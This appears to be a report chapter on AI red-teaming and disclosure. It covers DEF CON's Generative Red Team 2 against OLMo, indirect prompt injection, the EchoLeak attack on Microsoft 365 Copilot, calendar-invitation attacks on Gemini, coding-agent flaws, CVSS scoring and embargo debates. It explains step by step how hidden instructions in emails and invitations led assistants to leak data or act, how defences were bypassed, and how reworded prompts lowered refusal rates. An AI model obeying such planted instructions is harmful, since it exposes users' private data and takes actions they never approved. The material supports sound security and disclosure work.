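The 2024 event, Generative Red Team 2, began on 9 August at DEF CON 32. Its target was OLMo, an open language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The organisers paired the model with a safety classifier called WildGuard. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) write in *To Err is AI* that the organisers told a packed room that the hackers would fail to find any flaws.

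This was a joke, because the organisers had deliberately made the task possible. They gave participants a model card, a document describing a model's purpose and performance, but filled it with claims no model could meet and left out many details. Participants had to show OLMo behaviour that contradicted the card or belonged in it. A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, played the vendor, judged the reports and paid a bounty for those that justified changing the card.

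AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explains why the 2024 event differed from the one in 2023. Participants in 2023 had collected single examples of bad behaviour, any of which a vendor could dismiss as statistically irrelevant because every model makes some mistakes. For 2024, the organisers wanted evidence that a model tended to behave badly.

McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024), in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, give another reason for looking beyond single examples. A widely used model that refuses 99 per cent of the prompts that would otherwise produce toxic text will still produce billions of toxic answers. If each prompt that gets through counts as a vulnerability, the vendor might have to disclose billions, even if all have the same cause. The three authors preferred the word "flaw", which at this event meant unexpected behaviour outside the model's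 stated intent and scope.

### Why one bad answer proves little

One claim on OLMo's model card was that the model would refuse at least 95 per cent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. Suppose a tester asks 20 such questions and gets one bad answer. That result is consistent with the claim, because a model that fails exactly 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of failing at least once in 20 independent attempts.

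If eight of the 20 answers are bad, the result is much harder to attribute to chance. A model with a 5 per cent failure rate would give eight or more bad answers only about three times in a million, so the vendor would have good reason to think the claim is false for this kind of question.

The calculation works only if the tester reports every attempt. Someone who asks 1,000 questions and submits the worst 20 answers can make a good model look bad. At DEF CON, the software logged every prompt and answer, so the panel could check whether a participant had left out the model's good answers. A vendor could run the same check on its own hosted chatbot, but an outside researcher could not check the vendor's figures this way.

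### One report, from eight prompts to a prize

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a winning report in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. He had already earned a bounty for getting past OLMo's safeguards when the organisers raised the standard of proof. Confused by the new rules, he asked an organiser how a vulnerability differed from a flaw. The conversation gave him the idea of attacking the model card instead of the model.

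The card did not state whether OLMo was suitable for legal advice. Shea-Blymyer remembered a lawyer who had relied on ChatGPT for research, and began by trying to get OLMo to agree with common misunderstandings of the law. This often worked, but he had to read each reply closely to decide whether it was wrong. He then asked OLMo to summarise laws that did not exist, which was an easier test because any summary had to be invented. When he asked about an imaginary Nevada bill on AI sanitation, OLMo gave a bill number and explained the bill's purpose.

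He submitted eight prompts that produced false legal information with high probability, with statistics for each. The panel replied that the report was promising but needed 20 different prompts. Eight might have shown only that OLMo had trouble with a few odd questions. He wrote 12 more about other invented documents and resubmitted. The panel accepted the report, added a warning to the model card that OLMo's advice was no substitute for a qualified professional's, and gave him the prize for the best single submission.

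OLMo itself had not changed and could still invent a Nevada bill. McGregor and colleagues argue that the new warning makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistakes of lawyers who had submitted chatbot fabrications to courts. That seems optimistic, since a lawyer using a product built on OLMo may never see its model card. They also disclose that other OLMo documentation, which participants had not received, already ruled out legal advice, so the report had exposed a gap in the event's model card more than an unknown danger in the model.

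### The jailbreaker's route

Most participants had come to get past safeguards, and their reports fitted the new standard less easily. In *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, Farley recounts his weekend as a newcomer to AI testing. He had to ask what a model card was after the panel returned an early report and asked him to quote the part of the card he was disputing and compare the card's failure rate with the one he had observed.

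By the end of the first half-day of judging, the panel had many reports like his. According to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, the organisers raised the bounty for a change to the model card from $50 to $500. They also introduced a $50 payment for single prompts that made the model violate its card. They paid more than 20 of these smaller bounties, mostly for jailbreaks, and then excluded single jailbreaks from that tier because anyone who keeps guessing will eventually find one.

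Farley worked until three in the morning, ran 20 prompts 25 times each, and submitted the results. After the panel asked for still more data, he showed that a simple method of altering the wording of malicious requests reduced OLMo's refusal rate from the stated 90 per cent to between 66 and 72 per cent. The panel added these figures to the card. He earned $2,350 over the weekend, including a $1,000 prize for the greatest body of work.

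His finding was more useful than a list of successful prompts, because a business considering OLMo could now estimate how much protection it would lose. The figures matter much less to an attacker, who needs only one answer. A statistical threshold also works poorly for some harms. A company would want to know about a prompt that produced a working weapon design even if it succeeded only once in 1,000 attempts. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, whose proposal the event was testing, acknowledge that some failures are unacceptable even once.

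### What 200 reports demanded of the vendor

In two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. McGregor and colleagues compare each judgement to a small peer review. To save time, the panel fully reviewed only the reports that passed quicker checks. It returned most reports at the first stage, usually because the participant had demonstrated a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic.

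The panel graded reports on whether they showed a violation of the model card, whether published tests already covered the behaviour, and whether the evidence was sound. AI Village's *Rubric* calls this a crude version of CVSS. CVSS is difficult to apply to a harmful answer that damages no computer system. The panel's method avoids this problem by judging the model against the vendor's own description of it, but it does not rank harms by severity. False advice about scuba diving and a small statistical error in the card could both count as violations.

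Judging harm was also difficult. Whether OLMo should have answered a question sometimes depended on why the user was asking, and images or statements that are illegal in one country may be acceptable in another. The panel consulted legal experts and others who happened to be there. On the second day the organisers required reports in English because the judges struggled to grade Japanese and Korean. This was reasonable for a weekend contest, but it excluded a known weakness. Safeguards often work less well when a user switches languages, and Shea-Blymyer had used this for his first bounty.

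The reports also exposed a mistake by the vendor. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the event's system sent the request back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse it. OLMo did not always refuse, whereas a fixed refusal message would have blocked the answer every time. This setting was more permissive than the panel had expected, and the panel discovered it only while processing reports. Participants could not see it. McGregor and colleagues therefore want developers to document the whole system that users interact with, including its filters, not only the model.

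For future programmes, they recommend a template for reports and a tool for testers to label answers as safe or unsafe. They also suggest ranking participants by their past accuracy, because spot checks showed that some reports did not match the logged data. Commercial bug-bounty platforms already rank participants this way, which saves work but might keep out newcomers like the one who received the largest payout in Las Vegas.

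The event had no embargo. The organisers had promised to publish every report, appeal, prompt and answer, and AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Dataset* contains the raw data. Security researchers would call this full disclosure with the vendor's consent. It was fairly safe because the model was modest and open, so anyone could already download and attack it. McGregor and colleagues do not claim to have settled what a vendor should publish or when.

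The study is largely a vendor's account of its own programme, since most of its authors worked for the Allen Institute or the UL Research Institutes. Farley's diary supports its main points from a participant's perspective, including the repeated requests for data and the value of talking to the judges in person. But both winners who wrote about the event had good reason to view it favourably. Little is known about the views of participants whose reports were rejected.

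### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

The event tested a broader plan. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, presented at a conference on AI, ethics and society, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed adapting coordinated vulnerability disclosure to faults such as bias, which can occur without a break-in. Sven Cattell founded AI Village and helped organise both events, and Ghosh and Kaffee worked at Hugging Face.

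Their process begins with a longer model card. In it, the vendor states the system's intent, which is its purpose and expected performance, precisely enough to test. For a malware detector, this might include a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. The vendor also states the scope, which is mainly a list of known problems it cannot or will not fix in the next year. Anyone who finds the system behaving otherwise can send the vendor sample inputs, the outputs, and an explanation of how they contradict the card.

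A vendor can avoid valid reports by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues give the example of Mistral, a French developer whose model card was too sparse for their process. They accept that this may be legitimate for a bare model that other companies will build into products. Even then, a vendor that excludes a problem has to admit publicly that it exists, which gives customers some warning.

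To limit such exclusions, the paper proposes expanding the scope as people find new uses for a model. If enough users rely on a model for some purpose, the vendor must accept reports about that use, even if it did not plan for it. This rule might have changed the outcome of the OLMo report about bad legal advice. The panel responded by disclaiming legal advice, but if enough people were asking OLMo legal questions anyway, the vendor would have had to deal with the errors. The paper does not set the number of users that would trigger the rule. For a hosted chatbot, only the vendor would normally know how many people use it for a given purpose.

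The vendor would judge each report first, and the finder could appeal to an independent panel. A researcher whose ordinary vulnerability report is rejected can publish it and let others reproduce the bug. A statistical claim about bias is harder to settle in public, because the finder may have chosen unrepresentative examples and the vendor may be using confidentiality as an excuse to withhold data. The panel could examine that data privately and decide, but it would need the vendor's cooperation. The authors admit that taking the final decision away from vendors departs considerably from current practice.

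The 2024 event tested this part less than the others. AI Village had promised independent experts for disputes, and volunteers helped participants argue their cases. But the Allen Institute wanted the experiment to succeed, and all six challenges that McGregor and colleagues discuss concern the vendor's work. The event cannot show how a panel would fare against a company that could lose customers or a lawsuit.

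The last part of the plan is automated verification. The system would rerun the submitted samples to confirm a report, then keep them for testing later versions of the model. Regular retests would have recorded when Kolter's 2023 attacks stopped working on ChatGPT and when they started working again.

The authors also want vendors to add the reported samples to their training data. A model trained on those samples might pass every retest and still fail on similar inputs, as happened with the chatbots whose developers blocked only the published suffixes in 2023. A vendor would have to test the model on samples kept out of training, or on new ones, to find out whether it had fixed the underlying flaw.

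### Publicity or repair

The harshest criticism of the 2023 format came from people close to it. By the time AI Village announced the second event, it was describing single examples as a guide to where testers should look, not a substitute for a proper evaluation. The abstract of *Coordinated Disclosure for ML* (2024), a talk at the large security-industry conference RSAC, begins, "Red teaming is a validation step, not an accountability mechanism." On this view, a contest can show that a model fails, but it gives nobody the power to make the developer respond.

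The 2023 event provides plenty of evidence for that criticism. Eight companies got favourable attention for opening their models to hackers, and the White House got a public demonstration of its principles, but the companies did not have to fix anything by a deadline, report what they had fixed, or let the organisers publish results by company. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) calls the second event "less flashy and more procedural" and considers it a step in the right direction. It still raises the questions of whether the purpose of red-teaming is to reduce harm and how anyone would know that it had.

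Repair was only one of the organisers' stated aims. Chowdhury argued that public events find different problems because they draw on a wider range of people than the professional teams that companies hire. The finding about false premises supports her argument, because a specialist looking for clever attacks could easily miss that weakness. SeedAI and its partners also wanted people outside the industry to learn how the technology fails and to have a say in policy. According to *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024), Humane Intelligence's researchers acknowledged that public red-teaming was no substitute for other measures and that the contest had covered only text.

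These are good reasons to hold such events, but they do not excuse the lack of follow-up. The organisers could have taught the public just as much while requiring each company to publish a short account of what it had changed. The 2024 event came closer to this, since anyone could compare the model card before and after the weekend. However, it involved only one developer, a non-profit that already favoured openness, whereas the 2023 event attracted most of the leading companies. Organisers may therefore have to choose between setting strict terms and attracting the leading companies.

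Public contests have continued and have raised the same questions. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* praises OpenAI for inviting outsiders to test its models, but asks who decides what counts as evidence and how the findings affect the company's decisions. Gray Swan reported that participants in its 2025 contest with Britain's AI Security Institute got every model to produce every target behaviour many times. After such results, a developer learns little from another successful attack unless it reveals a new method or a change in the failure rate. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, reports on a second national challenge in 2026, which tested models in several of the languages and cultures of the Asia-Pacific region, a subject the Las Vegas judges had to exclude.

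## Prompt injection: from an academic workshop to Black Hat talks and numbered vulnerabilities

The judges at Generative Red Team 2 asked for statistics because one bad answer from a chatbot proves little. But one successful prompt injection can show that an AI assistant has a serious flaw, even if the attack rarely works. For example, a stranger's email might make the assistant hand over a confidential file. Since 2023, security researchers and vendors have increasingly treated such flaws like ordinary software bugs, with private reports, severity scores and CVE numbers.

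### Instructions from a stranger

In early prompt injections, users attacked the chatbot they were using, for example by telling it to ignore its developer's instructions and reveal them. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) considered attacks in which someone other than the user supplies the instructions. They called this indirect prompt injection, though many people now drop "indirect".

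A chatbot that searches the web or reads email adds what it finds to the same prompt as the user's question, and the model cannot reliably tell instructions from material it should only read. Greshake and colleagues compared processing such text to running a stranger's program. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page or email needs no access to the victim's account or to the model.

The researchers demonstrated this on Bing Chat (Microsoft's search chatbot), on code-completion tools, and on applications they had built with GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page a user had open in Microsoft's browser, and it followed instructions hidden on that page. The researchers also described attacks on products that were only starting to appear. In one, a personal assistant reads an email containing instructions, looks up private data and sends it to the attacker. Two years later, other researchers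 carried out a similar attack on Microsoft's office assistant.

Greshake and colleagues published their demonstrations and all their attack prompts, and warned that effective mitigations were lacking. As with many-shot jailbreaking, withholding the prompts would have achieved little, because the attack takes less skill, money and knowledge of the model than most attacks on machine learning.

### What a workshop offers

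The paper went online in February 2023 and was presented at Black Hat that August and at AISec in November. AISec is a long-running workshop on AI and security that meets alongside ACM CCS. IEEE Security and Privacy has hosted a similar workshop on deep learning.

Such workshops typically decide on submissions within a couple of months and have lower requirements than the main conference. Alongside finished studies, AISec takes position papers and papers on open problems, so authors can present an attack before they have measured how often it works or found a defence. This suited the work of Greshake and colleagues, which relied largely on demonstrations and qualitative observations. Reviewers at a leading conference might have asked for success rates across many models, which would have been out of date within months.

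A workshop also brings together people who seldom attend the same conference. Someone who trains models may see an injected instruction as another case of a model misreading its input, while a web security specialist is more likely to compare it with older attacks in which a website runs a visitor's text as a command. The specialist is also more likely to ask what the surrounding program allows the model to do. Workshops at machine-learning conferences can be even less formal. Many publish no proceedings, so authors can get comments on early work and later submit it to a full conference.

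The paper on indirect prompt injection had been public for nine months when AISec met, so the workshop did not affect when attackers could learn of the technique. The researchers got peer review and an academic publication from AISec. At Black Hat they reached people who buy, configure and defend software, and who were then deciding whether to let chatbots read their companies' email.

### EchoLeak

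Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails and documents. Fortune (2025) reports that the team spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. The team reported the flaw, which it called EchoLeak, to Microsoft in January 2025.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack step by step. The attacker sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files. Its answer then included a web address that contained confidential information. The program displaying the answer automatically loaded that address, which sent the information to the attacker. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack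 because the employee only had to use Copilot normally.

Microsoft had three defences in place. A classifier looked for injected instructions in incoming text, a filter removed outside links from answers, and the browser loaded content only from approved sites. Aim worded its email innocently enough to pass the classifier. The email made Copilot write the link in a form the filter did not recognise, and routed the request through an approved Microsoft service.

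The second and third failures were conventional programming mistakes. Engineers can extend a filter to cover every form of link, stop an approved service from fetching addresses for strangers, and test both repairs. The classifier is harder to repair because an attacker can keep rewording the email. Microsoft therefore probably patched the two programming mistakes but only mitigated the classifier's weakness.

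The fix also took nearly five months, which Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, described as on the "very high side", according to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*. The Decoder reports that Microsoft introduced a first fix in April but found new problems in May, and that Aim held back its findings until Microsoft had dealt with them. Microsoft made the final repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June 2025, Microsoft published an advisory for CVE-2025-32711 and Aim published its account. Microsoft reported no attacks on customers.

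EchoLeak stood out because the targeted user did not have to click anything. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a working commercial AI system. That seems too generous, since Willison (2025) wrote on the day of publication that he had seen attacks of this sort on a dozen products, and Aim's attack was a controlled demonstration with no known victims.

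Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send information out. Copilot needs the first two to function. Microsoft blocked one way to send information out, but an attacker who finds another can try again. Aim's researchers likewise told Fortune that the flaw came from the basic design of AI agents, systems that use a model to take actions for a user.

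*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on a ChatGPT research tool connected to a user's Gmail account. Hidden instructions in an email made the tool look up private messages and send their contents to the attacker. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might not have noticed. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

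In October 2025 another Copilot flaw, which let outsiders obtain information, also received a score of 9.3, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025). The entry describes the flaw as command injection, meaning that Copilot failed to neutralise commands in its input. The entry is too brief to show whether an attacker would have used Aim's method, but the result would have been much the same.

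### Calendar invitations that opened windows

A month after Aim's report, researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach reported a wider set of attacks on Google's Gemini assistants. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes the attacks, which the researchers presented at Black Hat that August.

The attacker sent the victim an email, a shared document or a calendar invitation containing instructions. When the victim asked Gemini about the day's meetings, Gemini read the invitation and followed the instructions in it. The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks on their own accounts. They made Gemini delete calendar events, reveal the contents of emails, start a video call that showed the victim, switch on a boiler and open the windows of a flat. Some attacks reached other applications on the victim's phone, because Gemini could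 launch them.

The researchers reported these attacks to Google's bug bounty programme on 22 February 2025 and also asked Google employees they knew to pass the report on. Google requested 90 days to develop and deploy mitigations, and met the researchers online on 6 March. In a statement of 26 June, which the paper includes, Google said that Gemini now asked users to confirm sensitive actions more often, handled web addresses more strictly, and used classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google also described the attacks as "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded them on video with working products.

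The researchers adapted a method from the car industry instead of using CVSS. The method combines the likelihood of an attack with its impact. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for factors such as the equipment and expertise the attacker needs. For example, an attack might require only the victim's email address and a routine question to Gemini, and anyone could prepare it in a day with a laptop and carry it out at any time. It would score 3 on four factors and 2 on the other two, an average of 2.67, which counts as very likely. If the attack opened someone's windows, which is a severe impact on this scale, the overall risk would be very high.

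By this method, the researchers rated 73 per cent of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. The figure is a share of the threats they chose to list, so it does not measure how often attacks succeed. The averaging is also questionable. An attack that required secret details of how Google had built the assistant would score 0 for knowledge, but could still average 2.5 and count as very likely. This flaw does not affect the calendar attacks, which required no secret knowledge.

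Nassi and colleagues estimated that mitigations could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. A confirmation step should be more dependable than a classifier, because ordinary code can block the action until the user agrees, whatever the model has read. But it works only if users read the request before approving it, and an assistant that asks permission for every action is not very useful. Google's classifiers, like Microsoft's, can miss attacks. An attacker who gets a malicious invitation past them can still give Gemini instructions, though Gemini should be able to do less in response.

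### Coding agents in 2026

By August 2026, researchers at Black Hat and DEF CON were attacking coding agents, which can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Novee (2026), a company that sells automated security testing, announced talks by its researcher Elad Meged on Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. According to the company's press release, one part of these products sometimes marked an attacker's material as safe, and another part with greater powers then acted on it.

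The most serious example was in Gemini CLI. Many software projects run such agents automatically to check code changes, including those proposed by outsiders, with nobody approving each action. In this unattended mode, older versions of Gemini CLI trusted the project's folder and loaded any settings it contained. An outsider could therefore submit malicious settings that ran commands on the project's machine before the sandbox that restricts the agent had started.

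Google's advisory supports Novee's claims about the score and the fix. OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, dates the advisory 24 April 2026 and lists a CVSS score of 10.0, the maximum. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the flaw affected versions before 0.39.1, some preview versions and a related tool for the code-hosting site GitHub. People who ran the new versions unattended had to review their projects and specify which folders to trust. Google warned that this could break existing automated checks.

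The attack in Novee's talk "No Prompt Required" worked every time without involving the model, so it is not strictly prompt injection. But it resulted from a similar mistake, since the software treated a stranger's material as if the owner had written it. It was also much easier to fix, because Google could change the rule about trusted folders and check that the new version enforced it. Nobody can write an equally firm rule about which sentences a model will follow.

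There is less evidence on the other two products, Claude Code and Codex. Novee's release quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that an attacker could obtain a project's access token and other secrets, but it gives no severity scores, CVE numbers or repair dates for either product. Novee was also advertising a product that finds such flaws.

### Why these flaws get CVE numbers

A CVE entry has to identify something that people can look up and, ideally, repair. The entry for Gemini CLI does this well by naming the program and the affected versions, so an administrator can check a computer and install the update. The Hacker News noted in April that the flaw had no CVE number yet, but Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists the same advisory as CVE-2026-12537.

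EchoLeak fits the CVE system less neatly because Microsoft runs Copilot itself, so customers cannot choose a version or install a patch. CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the entry is tagged as a service that exists only on the vendor's servers. Microsoft's advisory, copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), states that Microsoft had already dealt with the flaw and issued the number to be more transparent. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists Microsoft as the assigner and shows that it reserved the number on 9 April, two months before telling the public. Large vendors can assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products, so whether a flaw in a hosted AI service gets one depends partly on whether the vendor is willing to admit it.

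Both flaws also let people do things they clearly weren't allowed to do. A stranger who emails an employee has no right to read that employee's files, and someone who proposes a code change has no right to run commands on the project's machine. Each flaw had an obvious victim, and the company could repair at least part of the problem in the code around the model.

Most jailbreaks lack these features. The attacker uses their own account, anyone harmed by the answer may have no connection with the product, and the technique may work on several companies' models without a definite fix for any of them. Some company bounty programmes exclude jailbreaks for similar reasons. A jailbreak that got past a filter through a simple coding error would be an exception, since it would have a named product and a definite fix.

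CVSS also favours flaws with a conventional victim. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US government, gave EchoLeak 7.5 instead of Microsoft's 9.3. The two organisations agreed that an attacker could reach Copilot over a network without special access or help from the user. They disagreed about the damage:

| What the score considers | EchoLeak (Microsoft) | EchoLeak (NVD) | Gemini CLI (Google) |
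|---|---|---|---|
| Damage beyond the flawed component | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None | High |
| Loss of availability | None | None | High |
| Score | 9.3 | 7.5 | 10.0 |

CVSS version 3.1 assigns 0.56 to a high loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, 0.22 to a low loss and 0 to none. It combines the three values as 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A). NVD's assessment therefore gives 0.56, and Microsoft's gives 1 − (0.44 × 0.78), or about 0.66. The formula then adds a value for how easy the attack is, and raises the total if the damage extends beyond the flawed component. Counting that wider damage would lift NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the small loss of integrity accounts for the rest of the gap between the two scores.

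The main disagreement was therefore whether the harm extended beyond Copilot. Microsoft's answer, that it did, seems better, because the stolen information came from emails and documents that existed independently of Copilot. Both organisations could also have decided that the attack required the user to act, since it did nothing until the employee asked a question. That would have reduced Microsoft's score to 8.2.

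If an attack causes no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, its CVSS score is zero, no matter how easy the attack is. Even a dangerous jailbreak could get that score, so a severity scale for jailbreaks has to measure something else.

### Whether a talk date speeds repair

The dates in these cases give no sign that anyone hurried because of a possible Black Hat talk. Google published its advisory on Gemini CLI 103 days before Meged's Black Hat talk on the flaw and 107 days before his DEF CON talk. Novee had already released an account of it in April. Novee may have hoped to speak in Las Vegas when it reported the flaw, but the August date was not a deadline for fixing it.

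Google's reasons for acting before the August talk are less clear in the case of the calendar invitations. The 90 days it requested ended on 23 May 2025, and its statement describing the new defences followed on 26 June, more than a month before the talk. Google may have worked faster because it expected an embarrassing demonstration. But it had also received a detailed report with videos, agreed on a period for repairs and called the work high priority, any of which could also explain the timing.

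Aim gave Microsoft no fixed deadline and waited until the repair was complete in May. Google, which faced a scheduled talk, took about four months from report to statement, a broadly similar pace. Two cases are too few to show whether a scheduled talk makes a company respond faster, especially as the flaws differed and one company may be better organised.

The order of events is also misleading, because researchers often prefer to present a flaw after the vendor has fixed it, when they can show how it works without endangering users. Fixes would therefore tend to come before talks even if conference schedules had no effect on vendors. Testing whether scheduled talks prompt fixes would require comparing similar flaws with and without a scheduled talk, including flaws whose finders withdrew their talks because no fix was ready.

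The open-source project GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, offers some evidence about deadlines in general. It used to keep reported flaws secret for up to 90 days. Its security coordinator found that maintainers either fixed flaws within one to three weeks or usually missed the deadline, according to Linuxiac's *GNOME Cuts Security Disclosure Deadline From 90 to 30 Days* (2026). The extra time evidently did little to get the remaining flaws fixed. By contrast, vendors met over 95 per cent of Project Zero's deadlines. Large companies can assign paid engineers to a report as its deadline approaches, while many of GNOME's maintainers are volunteers.

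Novee's and Nassi's talks probably helped other vendors and customers more than they helped the companies they named. A business that had never read Google's advisory could learn in Las Vegas that an unattended coding agent should not trust code from strangers, though this does not speed up the original repair.

### The oss-security debate

In 2026 open-source maintainers began to doubt whether embargoes were still useful. They argued about it on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. The discussion concerned ordinary bugs that people find with language models, not prompt injection.

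Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, started the thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* on 28 April. His projects were receiving a flood of reports from people using language models. He suspected that anyone else using the same model could easily find the same bugs, so keeping them secret might be pointless. He also worried about leaks, because maintainers were using public AI services to write patches and advisories for flaws under embargo, and the companies running those services might train later models on the maintainers' input.

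Others confirmed the first suspicion from experience. Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography for Red Hat's Linux system, had seen separate groups report the same flaw while it was under embargo. Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) was getting duplicate reports within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bachmeyer (2026) concluded that maintainers should treat any bug found with a public language model as already known. An attacker who finds the same bug will not report it, so maintainers cannot tell whether it is still secret.

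Dahlman (2026) thought this went too far. He argued that a bug a small model finds on a desktop computer is easy to rediscover, but one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing to find may not be. He also pointed out that language models had become much better at finding flaws than at writing secure code. In his view, abandoning embargoes would not produce patches any faster and would interrupt maintainers with emergencies that could have waited.

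Tarreau (2026), another kernel developer, replied that the size of the model mattered less than the finder's persistence, since someone could run a small model repeatedly until it found the flaw. He had already stopped relying on embargoes, and instead merged fixes straight away and left unnecessary details out of the public description. This protects users who update promptly, but Yves-Alexis Perez objected, in an exchange with Greg KH, that it also hides security fixes from the people who package software for others, who may not realise they need to pass on an ordinary-looking change.

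The evidence for leaks through AI services was weaker. In a second message, Stanley passed on replies from colleagues who wanted to keep embargoes. They noted that under some business contracts, the AI company agrees not to train on customers' text. They also estimated that new information took about six months to reach a public model, while his projects kept flaws secret for 90 days at most. Stanley was not confident that either protection would last.

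Stanley's more immediate problem was that his teams could no longer manage reports privately. They were breaking embargoes by accident, and only a few overworked people could help with a secret report. Making reports public would let many more people work on them. He did not adopt this as a general rule, but he continued to advise colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary.

A poster using the name and sales address of a company called ROI AI (2026) complained that OpenStack had made one of its reports public, and wrote that it would not have reported the bug if it had known this would happen. Bachmeyer suspected that the messages were machine-written marketing. Even so, immediate publication has a real drawback, because finders who disapprove of it may stop reporting flaws. ROI AI also doubted that duplicates were common, because nobody had told it that any of its dozen reports was a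 duplicate. That is poor evidence against the maintainers' view, since they see everybody's reports and may not answer each one.

### Shorter embargoes, and where the argument stops

The Linux kernel has the strictest rule. Its documentation now tells anyone who used AI to find a bug to treat the bug as public. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, wrote in May that such bugs were "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware. On a private list, finders cannot see what others have already reported, so maintainers spend their time pointing people to fixes that are weeks old. A draft of the rule asked finders not to post working exploit code with their reports, which preserves a little secrecy for the most dangerous part. According to Coopersmith (2026), the developers of several widely used programs for looking up internet addresses also seemed to agree with Stanley.

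Other projects kept embargoes but shortened them. CPANSec, which handles security for a large archive of Perl software, cut its default from 28 days to 14. It considered immediate publication unfair to volunteers, who can request more time. GNOME cut its embargo from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from August 2026. Sebastian Pipping, also on the list, objected that several reports could arrive at nearly the same time and that GNOME's pattern might not hold elsewhere. Coopersmith replied that GNOME had found that very few flaws still open after 30 days got fixed in the next 60, so the extra secrecy was wasted. He said GNOME had not claimed to fix most flaws within 30 days.

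Short embargoes can work when everyone keeps to them. Linux distributors share advance warnings on a private list with a 14-day maximum. According to Openwall, which hosts the list, an OpenStack flaw spent 11.7 days there in February 2026 and a group of Linux flaws spent 14.2 days there in February and March. These periods don't include the time before distributors were warned, when developers may have worked on a patch for weeks.

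The argument for treating AI-assisted discoveries as public is strongest for software whose code anyone can read. Gemini CLI is open source, so another researcher could have asked a model to look for the same mistake. Copilot's code is not public, and Aim's team needed three months to understand the product. Someone else might still have found EchoLeak by sending many test emails, perhaps with a model's help, but duplicate reports about the Linux kernel do not show how likely that was.

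Publishing an unfixed flaw also affects the two products differently. Gemini CLI users who heard of the problem could have stopped running the agent on strangers' code until a patch arrived. Copilot's customers could have switched it off or restricted what it read, but they could not have repaired it, and anyone able to email them could have tried the attack. With a flaw like EchoLeak, an embargo gives the vendor time to block the known ways of getting data out. It need not last until models can reliably ignore a stranger's instructions, because nobody knows when that will be.

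## Company bounty programmes for jailbreaks

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE number and a severity score. Jailbreaks rarely get either, and a company may not accept reports of them. Whether it does depends on the scope of its disclosure policy, which lists the products outsiders may test and the kinds of flaw they may report.

HackerOne, which hosts bounty programmes for other companies, defines a vulnerability in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* as a software bug that lets an attacker violate an "expressed security policy". A company that leaves jailbreaks out of its policy can therefore decline to treat them as vulnerabilities. Anyone who reports one may get no payment or reply, and the policy may not protect them from legal action.

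OpenAI's bounty terms depend heavily on the type of flaw. Its security bounty covers a bug that lets one ChatGPT customer read another's data. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports base rewards of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one.

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for flaws specific to AI, with rewards of up to $7,500, according to DIGIT. It covers prompt injections that hijack a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easier to confirm but excludes less reliable attacks, which can still be dangerous because an attacker can keep trying.

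OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks. The company pays for them in private programmes on specific dangers, mainly biological weapons, and may make exceptions for other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a definite fix. Someone who gets ChatGPT to explain how to build a bomb can report it, but OpenAI has no standing offer to pay for the report.

OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* (2025) also rules out CVE numbers for jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model invents). OpenAI generally does not issue CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers, so a flaw like EchoLeak in ChatGPT would usually get no entry in the public register.

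### What 264 vendors accept

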